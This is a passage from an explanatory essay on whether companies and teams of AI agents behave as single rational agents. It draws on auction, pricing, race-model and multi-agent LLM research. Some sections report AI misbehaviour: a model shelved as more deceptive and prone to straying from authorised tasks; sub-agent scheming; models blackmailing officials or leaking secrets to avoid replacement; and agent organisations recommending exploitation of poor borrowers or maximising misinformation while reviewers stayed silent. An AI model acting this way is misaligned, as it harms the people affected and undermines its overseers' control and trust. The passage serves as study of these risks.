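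Firms there sold most power under contracts signed in advance. When demand on the day differed from the plan, the grid operator ran an auction to adjust supply. Each firm submitted a schedule of how much it would produce at each price, and all the winning sellers received the same price. Hortaçsu and Puller studied early-evening auctions on weekdays from September 2001 to January 2003. For each auction, they calculated each firm's most profitable schedule, given its costs and its rivals' actual offers. They scored the firm's real schedule on a scale from 0% (the profit from staying out of the auction) to 100% (the most it could have earned).

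| Firm | Profit available ($ per hour) | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 4,333 | 79% |
| TXU | 3,159 | 39% |
| Central Power and Light | 2,407 | 8% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | 2,380 | 6% |
| Calpine | 2,214 | 37% |
| City of Bryan | 488 | 45% |

Hortaçsu and Puller conclude that firms with large stakes came close to maximising profit. This was true of Reliant, but TXU, the largest power company in the state, captured only 39% of the available profit, less than the small utility owned by the city of Bryan. Still, among firms that did their own bidding, an extra 100 megawatts of potential sales was associated, on average, with capturing about 9 percentage points more of the available profit. The two worst performers would have done better by staying out of the market.

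The low scorers mostly asked too much for extra power and so sold too little. They had enough information to do better. Any of the firms could have assumed that rivals would repeat their offers from three days earlier and chosen the best response. Hortaçsu and Puller found that this crude strategy would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 with perfect hindsight.

One explanation is that bidding well was not worth the trouble. A market participant told the researchers that a simple trading operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run, and the auction handled only 2–5% of the state's electricity. Assuming the firms made no mistakes in their contracts, they earned on average about 80% of the maximum profit across both markets. A small firm that ignored the auction might therefore have been maximising profit, once the cost of working out good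 bids is included.

Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, returned to the same market and found this explanation insufficient. They estimated that bidding well instead of sitting out would have been worth between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year to each of the 12 firms they modelled. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that every hour of the year is as profitable as a busy evening hour. But a quarter of the lowest estimate would still cover the annual cost of a trading desk.

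They suggest that the firms differed in how far they reasoned about one another. In their model, a level-0 firm ignores its rivals and offers almost nothing beyond its contracts. A level-1 firm assumes its rivals are level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 firm assumes they are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Every firm above level 0 maximises profit given its beliefs, but it underestimates its rivals. The researchers let a firm's likely level depend only on its size. Over 99 auctions, the model explained 67% of the variation in profits, compared with 49% for a model in which every firm responded perfectly to its rivals' actual offers. They estimated that the smallest firm had about a one-half chance of being at level 0.

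In October and November 2002 a nuclear plant went offline, removing about 2,300 megawatts from the market. With less competition for each sale, a strategic seller should have made its supply less responsive to price. The three largest firms did so, but the three smallest seemed not to notice the change, although they did adjust when their own costs changed. This natural experiment is close to the kind of intervention that Jørgensen and colleagues' test requires, because the outage changed what the firms' actions would achieve. The limited-reasoning model, fitted without data from the outage, explained 56% of the variation in profits during it, while the best-response model explained 25%.

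Market selection had little visible effect. Only one firm in the later study had changed hands by 2005, four years after the market opened. Hortaçsu and Puller estimated that scores improved by about 3 percentage points every 100 days, but the later study, which covers only six months, found almost no learning.

A regulator who wrongly assumed that firms maximise profit could have made an expensive mistake. In the auctions with complete enough data, generating the power cost $6,303 an hour more than it would have if every firm had offered power at cost. An economist who assumed that every firm maximised profit would have blamed market power for the whole difference. Hortaçsu and Puller attribute $1,203 to the strategic firms and $5,100 to the rest, whose low-cost plants often stood idle because the firms had asked too high a price. Simulations by Hortaçsu and colleagues suggest that merging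 the smallest firm's bidding operation with the largest firm's would have lowered production costs, since better bidding would have outweighed the loss of competition. Costs rose when they simulated a merger between a medium-sized firm and a large one.

### Chains with one price

Unlike the small Texan firms, which were new to their auction, supermarkets have set prices for a century, yet the profit-maximising model conspicuously fails for them too in one way. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow used checkout data from 73 chains of food shops, drugstores and general stores. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their shops, although incomes and competition varied widely between neighbourhoods. They estimated how sensitive customers were to price in each shop and calculated the most profitable local prices. By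 their estimate, the median chain lost about $16 million a year in profit by not charging those prices.

Chains whose customers were less sensitive to price did charge more on average, roughly as the theory predicts. The model could therefore help an analyst predict which of two chains charges more, but not which shops within a chain charge more. During the recession that began in 2007, for instance, a chain's prices in one county responded to falling house prices in distant counties where it also had shops.

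A chain that does this is clearly acting as one unit, since head office decides for every shop. Whether it is maximising profit depends on why head office chooses uniform prices. People in the industry often mentioned inertia and the risk to the brand if customers discovered that they were paying more than people across town. Managers may also be unable to estimate each shop's demand precisely. If the fear of angry customers is justified, the estimate of $16 million in forgone profit may be too high, because it does not count the sales that varied prices would lose. An economist who invokes such a cost needs an independent measure of it, since some utility function can be found to fit any prices.

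### Committees in the laboratory

Experiments with small groups allow a more direct comparison with individuals. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews this research and concludes that groups are more likely than individuals to make the choices that standard game theory predicts.

Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012), a summary by an editor of the journal that published the review, describes several of the experiments. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to half the average of the others' choices wins. If the others choose at random, their average is about 50, so the best choice is 25. If the others all reason this way and choose 25, the best choice is about 12. Repeating this reasoning leads to zero, the only equilibrium. Groups choose lower numbers than individuals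 do, which puts them nearer the equilibrium, but a player who chooses zero usually loses because most opponents don't carry the reasoning that far.

Groups also make fewer errors of logic. In one puzzle, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely than the first, yet 85% of individuals chose it in early research. The error is less common in groups of two and rarer still in groups of three.

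The trust game shows how this sort of rationality can leave both players worse off. One player receives some money and can send part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. A purely selfish second player returns nothing, so a first player who expects this sends nothing, and both miss the gain from tripling. Groups send less and return less than individuals do.

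*Suggested further reading*, a companion list by Charness and Sutter, reports more mixed results. When a proposer divides a sum and a responder can only accept or reject the offer, groups demand about 10 percentage points more for themselves than individuals do. In a game resembling employment, groups whose members discussed the decision by online chat offered lower wages and made less effort than individuals, but groups that met face to face made more effort. Two studies found no systematic difference in how closely groups and individuals obey the axioms of expected utility. Some studies find that groups take more risks than individuals, and others find that they take fewer.

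These findings support the one-player model less than the review's title suggests, because a rational agent need not be selfish. They indicate that deliberation makes people's choices more strategic and more self-interested, which brings a board of directors closer to a profit maximiser, but they contain little evidence that it makes those choices fit one stable utility function better. The groups were also very small, usually two to five people who worked together for about an hour, with no departments, careers or chain of command.

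### Developers in a race

Forecasts about AI often treat each developer as a single player. The best-known formal version is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

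A team's utility is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 to 1. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all teams choose the same s. A team that adds a little safety benefits if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. But each unit of safety also lowers its chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, and losing to an equally careful rival costs it es. In equilibrium the two effects balance:

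1/n = es/μ, so s = μ/(ne),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 0.5, the probability of disaster is as follows.

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 75% | 90% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because skill then decides the race more often and teams gain less by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. Two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 face a 50% risk when neither knows its own or the other's capability. If each learns only its own capability, the risk rises to 78% on average. If both capabilities are public, it averages 67% even in the safest equilibrium. Public information is most dangerous when the teams are equally capable, because each can then win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep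 reducing safety until none is left.

These results rest on strong assumptions. There is one winner, and each team chooses its safety level once. Each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, although in practice some safety work also makes an AI model more useful. The race model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, as well as the engineers and executives who may disagree inside each company. It also assumes that every team finds its best response in a contest held only once, whereas many firms in Texas failed to find theirs in an auction held every hour. The race model is therefore more useful for showing which pressures developers face than for predicting how far a particular company will yield to them.

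### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had called off the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

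OpenAI's decision to hold back a product is consistent with the race model, though it seems to contradict the picture of a reckless race. The model predicts some safety in most cases, and it concerns building an AI rather than releasing a product. OpenAI kept developing models and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The decision is also what a company interested only in profit might have made. Write G for the profit that OpenAI expected to lose by not releasing the model, p for the probability that a release would lead to a serious incident, L for what the incident would cost the company in lawsuits and lost customers, and H for the harm to everyone else. If the company gives that harm a weight w, it does better to hold the model back when

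p(L + wH) > G.

Suppose G is $200 million, p is 5% and L is $5 billion. Then pL is $250 million, which is more than G, so the company should shelve the model even if w is zero. If L were only $2 billion, pL would be $100 million, and a company that shelved the model would have to care about something besides its own losses. Outsiders don't know G, p or L, so they cannot work out w from one decision.

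The decision need not have come from weighing costs. Jain's explanation, that the model fell short of a standard, is what Cyert and March would expect from an organisation that sets itself a target and acts when it misses. Such a firm might be stricter or more lenient about a release than a profit maximiser would be. The safety staff may also have been able to block a release whatever the commercial staff wanted, in which case the episode is better evidence of who held a veto than of the company's goals.

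Later decisions could help separate these explanations if the motives favoured different choices. A company that cares only about lawsuits and customers would probably be less strict with a model it uses only internally, or with a flaw whose victims could never trace the harm to its source. It would probably become stricter if the law made developers liable for more kinds of damage. A company that follows a fixed standard would probably keep to it even when a rival is about to release something better, at least until someone rewrites the standard. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This suggests the September decision was not an exception, but a company worried mainly about its reputation would also have good reason to publish that statement.

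## Organisations of AI agents with a common goal

Economists have studied groups with a common goal since the 1950s, and their theory explains why such a goal is not enough to make a group act as one agent. Companies are hard to model as one agent partly because the people in them want different things. A developer who builds a team of AI agents seems able to remove this source of difficulty by writing the same goal into every member's instructions.

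Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. He places team theory between individual decision theory and game theory. *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (Marschak and Radner, 1958) is a draft of part of what became the standard book on the subject. Team members share one utility function, so none of them gains by lying or slacking. The remaining problems are who should know what, who should decide what, and which rule each member should follow, given what it knows.

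### Two agents and two private bits

In a small example, agents A and B each see a private, independent random bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without communicating, each picks 0 or 1. They win together if their picks match, unless both bits are 1, in which case they win if their picks differ.

Write a₀ and a₁ for A's picks when its bit is 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ for B's. To win every time, the agents would need picks that meet four conditions:

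a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁.

The first three make all four picks equal, which contradicts the fourth. Any pair of rules therefore fails in at least one of the four equally likely cases, so the agents win at most 75% of the time. They reach 75% if both always pick 0. Random picks don't help, even if both agents see the same coin toss, because a random mixture of rules wins only as often as those rules do on average.

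Agents that pool what they see can win 100% of the time. One message is enough: A sends its bit to B and always picks 0, and B picks 1 only if both bits are 1. If a win is worth $100, the message adds $25 on average, so the team should pay for a communication channel that costs less than $25 and do without a dearer one. (Quantum physics allows something in between. Agents that share entangled particles can win about 85% of the time without a message, and Deshpande and Kulkarni (2023), in *The Quantum Advantage in Binary Teams and the Coordination Dilemma*, worked out which two-agent problems of this type benefit.)

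An analyst who modelled the pair as one player with all its members' knowledge would predict a win in every round. The pair would lose at least a quarter of the time, even though the agents want the same thing and make no mistakes. The analyst could fix the model by imagining a single player who chooses both agents' rules in advance. But the possible rules depend on what each agent sees, so the analyst would still need to know how information is divided within the group.

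### Planning for several agents at once

The best rules are much harder to find when agents act over several steps. Computer scientists study this with a model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which agents share one reward and each sees only part of the situation. Suppose two agents each act five times, choosing between two actions each time and making one of two possible observations between actions. Each agent's plan must cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible decision points, so each agent has 2³¹, or about two billion, possible plans. Together, the two agents have about 4.6 billion billion possible combinations of plans.

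An agent working alone may have as many possible plans as a member of a two-agent team, but it can condense everything it has seen into a single estimate of the situation and plan from that. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that teams generally have no such estimate. Each member's best action depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they have seen, and the member knows neither.

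*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that decentralised control is NEXP-complete for two or more agents with a fixed number of steps. No algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, and in practice the time may grow doubly exponentially with the problem's size. A team's problem therefore can't generally be solved by a simple conversion to a single agent's problem and the use of existing methods.

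This is a worst case, and *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) identifies easier ones, such as tasks in which no agent's actions affect what another agent sees or can do. Still, a team whose members share a goal will often follow a plan much worse than the optimal one. An economist who predicts a team's behaviour from its optimal plan assumes that someone has found that plan, which may be too hard to do.

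### Sub-agents as employees

Team theory assumes that members' interests coincide. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that developers of LLM agents can't take this for granted. It considers systems in which a supervisor agent divides a task among sub-agents and combines their answers. It compares the supervisor to an owner with employees, because the sub-agents know things that the supervisor does not and may have different goals.

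Each sub-agent has its own context window (the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once), which contains material the supervisor has not read. The supervisor may not see the sub-agent's written reasoning either, and that reasoning can misrepresent how the sub-agent reached its answer.

Economists distinguish between hidden actions, such as an employee's laziness, and hidden information about what someone is like, such as a job applicant's lack of skill. Rauba and colleagues apply this distinction to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. A sub-agent that secretly works against its instructions is taking a hidden action. One that behaves well until it has gained its supervisor's trust is hiding what it is like. AI researchers call these "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion", but Rauba and colleagues consider the new terms unnecessary and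 prefer the economists' because they come with remedies. Monitoring and rewards for good results discourage hidden actions, while tests before deployment can reveal what a sub-agent is like.

Rauba and colleagues argue that even if an AI supervisor, unlike a human manager, could observe everything its sub-agents do, it would not know their intentions, because nobody can reliably interpret a model's internal computations. Monitoring also takes resources, and if it didn't, there would be little reason to delegate. A supervisor could check a random sample of the work, as tax inspectors do, but it would still know less than its sub-agents.

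Another objection is that sub-agents have no interests of their own. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in response, in which models from several developers sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These experiments show that conflicts of interest can arise, but the experimenters set them up deliberately, and a sub-agent that has to summarise ten web pages faces no such conflict.

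Rauba and colleagues also defend treating LLM agents as rational, with much the same argument as Hadfield and Koh. The weak point is again uncertainty about which aims the agents have learned, and this also affects the remedies. An owner can motivate an employee with a bonus because the owner knows that employees like money, but it isn't clear what would serve as a bonus for a language model. Rauba and colleagues also recommend restricting what sub-agents can do, which doesn't depend on knowing their aims.

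Team theory and the principal-agent model therefore give different explanations of why a group of agents might fail its owner. If the cause is that the agents have different information, they should do better once they share it. If the cause is conflicting aims, they might hide or distort information even when sharing it is easy.

### Consultants and programmers

The most detailed evidence so far comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. The paper defines an AI organisation as a multi-agent system whose members have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. It uses 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics to compare such organisations with single agents running the same model.

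Shen and colleagues gave ten tasks to an AI consultancy, in which managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a proposal for a client. Each of these tasks was based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wants to earn more from its loans and observes that its most profitable customers are often poor or from minorities. The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager assigned work to programmers who approved one another's code. One was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

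For the consultancy, seven AI models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on its business value and on how well it followed principles adapted from Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs and counted views, false articles, costs and missed cases of sepsis. To make the comparison fair, they told the single consultant to simulate a discussion among the same roles and gave the single programmer extra rounds of work.

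With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on adherence to the specification. In the consultancy tasks, the gap in adherence averaged 2.92 points, nearly half the scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals scored very high on ethics. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. When the task was to expand a social media company, for instance, single agents averaged 6.53 and organisations 3.41.

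AI graders might give higher scores for cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI graders. The gap was somewhat smaller with human raters but still large. The raters were not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal.

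The business scores are less informative, because the grading instructions penalised proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. An agent that declined to exploit poor borrowers would lose marks for business value almost automatically. In the bank task, one agent working alone refused and proposed responsible lending instead, which scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. An organisation proposed targeting postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators, which scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

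### Why the organisations behaved worse

After reading the transcripts, Shen and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. The first is that dividing a task narrows what each agent thinks about. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not. Constraints that a manager left out of a sub-task's description tended to disappear. A single agent always had the whole problem in view and always reasoned explicitly about ethics.

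The second mechanism is that agents who noticed a problem failed to correct the others. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. In the software team, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the code. One programmer had written a fairly balanced ranking program but approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, and did not point out the conflict.

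In another run of the news task, an organisation's documentation listed minimising misinformation as a goal, but its code ranked the articles most likely to be false highest. As a result, 88% of its recommendations were false, and they attracted 4.1 million views. A single agent's recommendations were 20% false and attracted 2.7 million views. Different agents had written the documentation and the code, and neither checked the other's work. This looks more like a programming error than a choice, and it improved the business score only because false articles were more popular.

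These transcripts fit team theory better than the principal-agent model, because they show agents that lacked information or deferred to one another, and little sign of agents with secret aims. But the evidence for these mechanisms comes from interpreting transcripts, not from experiments. One test would be to write the ethical constraint into every sub-task. This should close much of the gap if agents neglect the constraint because they never see it, but less of it if the organisation behaves like one agent that cares less about ethics.

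Shen and colleagues sampled 90 ways of organising the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different hierarchies, roles and lines of communication. In some, they instructed some of the agents to ignore ethics. The gap did not depend strongly on structure, although hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered both the ethics and business scores. A larger share of agents with ordinary instructions raised the ethics score and lowered the business score.

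Mixed organisations were also inefficient. An organisation was efficient if no other beat it on one score without doing worse on the other, and every efficient organisation consisted either entirely of agents told to ignore ethics or entirely of agents with ordinary instructions. Groups with conflicting instructions thus missed possible gains, as committees of people with vetoes often do.

### How far the result extends

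A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. The table gives the organisations' lead on business scores and their shortfall in adherence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business lead, Opus 4.1 | Business lead, Opus 4.5 | Adherence shortfall, Opus 4.1 | Adherence shortfall, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.550 | 0.062 | 0.483 | 0.045 |
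| Sepsis treatment | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.087 | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the organisations lost almost all of their business advantage along with their ethical disadvantage. This suggests that much of the advantage came from being willing to do what single agents would not. In the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and organisations more ethical by the same amount, so the gap between them remained. Training individual models better can therefore improve an organisation's behaviour, but developers can't rely on it to do so.

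The result does not hold for every developer's models. Claude Sonnet 4 showed similarly large gaps, but the two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in an organisation. GPT-5-mini often failed to send correctly formatted emails, so its organisations were frequently less effective than single agents. When Shen and colleagues graded OpenAI's models against OpenAI's published specification, they found differences in only some scenarios. All five models date from 2025. The researchers chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, so the size of the gap in everyday work is unknown.

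### When extra agents help

Effectiveness is easier to measure on tasks without such conflicts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In "independent" teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without checking them. In "centralised" teams, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. The percentages below are changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

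| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in a game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied very widely, depending largely on whether agents could work on parts of the task at the same time. In financial analysis, one agent can study regulatory filings while another reads the news. To craft an object in the game, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the object. A team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages about these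 quick steps.

Kim and colleagues also tried to predict success rates from measurable features of the model, task and team. Their full formula explained 37.3% of the variance in combinations they left out when fitting it. A simpler formula with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so the detailed measures of coordination, such as message traffic and duplicated work, added very little. The full formula explained 41.3% with a measure of capability based on the tasks themselves.

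The formula was better at ranking designs than at predicting how well they would do. It picked the best design for 87% of the held-out combinations, compared with 20% for a random guess. But it predicted success rates poorly for a type of task it had not been fitted to.

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task's problems. This rule was correct for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with the software or command-line task. The regression supports the rule less firmly than they suggest. When they accounted for correlation between results on the same task, the interaction between a single agent's success and team size was no longer reliable. The single agent's success rate remained a strong predictor, but mainly because teams do well on tasks that single agents do well on.

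### Handing work over

A theoretical dispute helps explain why results vary so much. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) start from a theorem of information theory that processing a message cannot add information about its source. An agent that reads another agent's summary therefore learns no more about the original material than an agent that reads the material itself. In their experiments on questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or outperformed teams when both could use the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for reasoning. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the team uses more tokens.

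Other researchers have proved that a team's advantage grows without limit as tasks require more steps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) reconciles the two positions with a model in which an agent makes more errors as its context fills up, and each handover between agents adds its own risk of failure. Suppose an agent fails 2% of the time at each step with a fresh context and 10% with a crowded one. If a handover adds 5 percentage points, fresh agents working in sequence fail about 7% of the time per step and do better than a single agent on long enough tasks. If it adds 9 points, they fail about 11% of the time and never do better than a single agent.

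Whether dividing the work helps depends on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) compares approaches to writing programs together with proofs that they are correct. Dividing the work into sub-goals clearly helped Gemini 3, while Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better as single agents working step by step. An economist could not have predicted which arrangement would do better from the task and the goal alone.

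Speed is another reason to use a team. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, borrowed a formula for the speed of linked computers, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job can be done in parallel, s workers can finish it at most

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one. Five workers can therefore speed up a job by at most 3.6 times if p is 0.9, by 1.7 times if p is 0.5, and by 1.2 times if p is 0.2.

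The researchers gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 programming sub-tasks, which varied in how many sub-tasks depended on others. Teams with work assigned in advance had a median speed-up of 1.36 over a single agent. Teams that divided up the work themselves had a median of 0.88, which is slower than a single agent. Agents in these self-organising teams overwrote one another's files and started sub-tasks before the earlier ones they relied on were finished. Their programs failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work. One advantage of self-organising teams was that other agents could take over a slow agent's remaining work.

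All the members of these teams were copies of one model with the same goal, so the difference came from how they divided the work. On tasks with many dependencies, Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams with assigned work used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent but worked only 1.13 times as fast.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web-development tasks. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total number of tokens kept rising as the team grew. For example, if one agent used 100,000 tokens and eight used 30,000 each, the average would fall by 70% but the total would rise to 240,000. The lowest average therefore does not show that eight agents are best, and the comparison did not measure whether larger teams built better applications.

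### How teams of agents fail

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the failures of LLM agents. For multi-agent systems, it draws on a list of 14 failure modes that other researchers compiled from records of agents at work. These fall into three groups: unclear specifications of tasks or roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Here "misalignment" means that agents misunderstand or ignore one another, not that they have bad aims.

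Kim and colleagues measured how often four kinds of error occurred in different teams. In decentralised teams, agents debated one another without a coordinator.

| Error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulating numerical errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Forgetting earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
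| Failing to coordinate | none | none | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Agents that worked separately made about as many errors as a single agent, which is unsurprising because models tend to make the same mistakes. Debate and central checking reduced all three types of error that single agents make, but introduced some coordination failures. These failures rose to 12.4% in teams with both a coordinator and direct discussion between members.

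Kim and colleagues' coordinators succeeded at recovering forgotten information, whereas ethical constraints disappeared in Shen and colleagues' organisations despite managers and reviewers. These results may be compatible, because Kim and colleagues counted errors that affected whether an agent solved its task. A coordinator that notices a missing sales figure helps its team produce the right answer, but noticing a missing rule against exploiting poor borrowers may make it harder for the team to give the client what it asked for.

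## Whether individual AI agents choose consistently

An analyst can predict a group's behaviour from its members' equilibrium only if each member keeps the same preferences from one choice to the next and acts on its beliefs. Researchers test language models for both by asking many related questions and checking whether one utility function could explain all the answers.

Many of the questions test von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Under independence, for example, a model that prefers a guaranteed $50 to a 60% chance of $100 should also prefer a 50% chance of $50 to a 30% chance of $100, because the second pair adds the same coin toss to both options, with no payout if the toss is lost.

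### A test for purchases

These conditions cover every possible gamble, but an experimenter can ask about only some of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends tests that economists designed for limited data. The best-known test applies to purchases from a budget. Suppose an agent has €10 a day to spend on apples and bread.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | The agent buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
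|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €1 | €2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | €8 |
| Tuesday | €2 | €1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | €8 |

On each day, the agent could have bought the other day's basket and had €2 left for more food. Its choice on Monday therefore implies that it prefers Monday's basket, while its choice on Tuesday implies that it prefers Tuesday's. No utility function that increases with the amount of food can explain both purchases.

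The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that appear only across a chain of purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with the amount of each good can explain them. If a model's purchases satisfy GARP, further analysis of them can't rule out that the model was maximising such a function.

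Economists measure the size of a failure with an efficiency index, which is the largest fraction of the budget at which the contradictions disappear. In the example it is 0.8, because with less than €8 the agent could not have afforded the other basket on either day. People often violate GARP. In an experiment analysed in *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev 2026), 154 people each made choices from 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the average index was 0.870. In a 2023 experiment that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, but it had fewer chances to contradict itself because it faced only two goods and relatively few budgets.

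### Twelve models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models that answer without writing out any reasoning. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and had to answer with a single token, such as A or B. They read the probability of each answer directly for the seven models with public weights. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly estimated it by asking the same question many times.

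A test of transitivity used sets of three portfolios in which two of a model's choices implied a ranking. The score is the share of sets in which the remaining choice agreed with that ranking. Eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk than another, all twelve models chose it every time.

The models did much worse when the researchers changed things that should not matter. When A and B were the same portfolio, an unbiased model would give each label half the probability, but nine of the twelve models gave one label more than 95% on average. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it can matter when they are close. The high transitivity scores partly hide the bias because the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the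 results.

Suppose a model's preference for portfolio X over Y adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing X, and listing a portfolio first adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing it. The model then chooses X 95% of the time when X comes first, but only 27% when Y does. Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes the bias and recovers the preference for X, but a user who asks only once, with Y first, will probably get Y.

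Irrelevant options also changed the models' choices. The researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and risk, and checked whether the odds between the original two stayed the same, which is a different condition from the independence axiom. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model. A score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. After a change that large, a model that had favoured one portfolio by 1,000 to 1 would still almost always choose it, but odds of 3 to 1 in favour could become 5 to 1 against. An analyst can therefore trust these models' rankings more when a model strongly prefers one option.

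The researchers also estimated each model's attitude to risk by fitting the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

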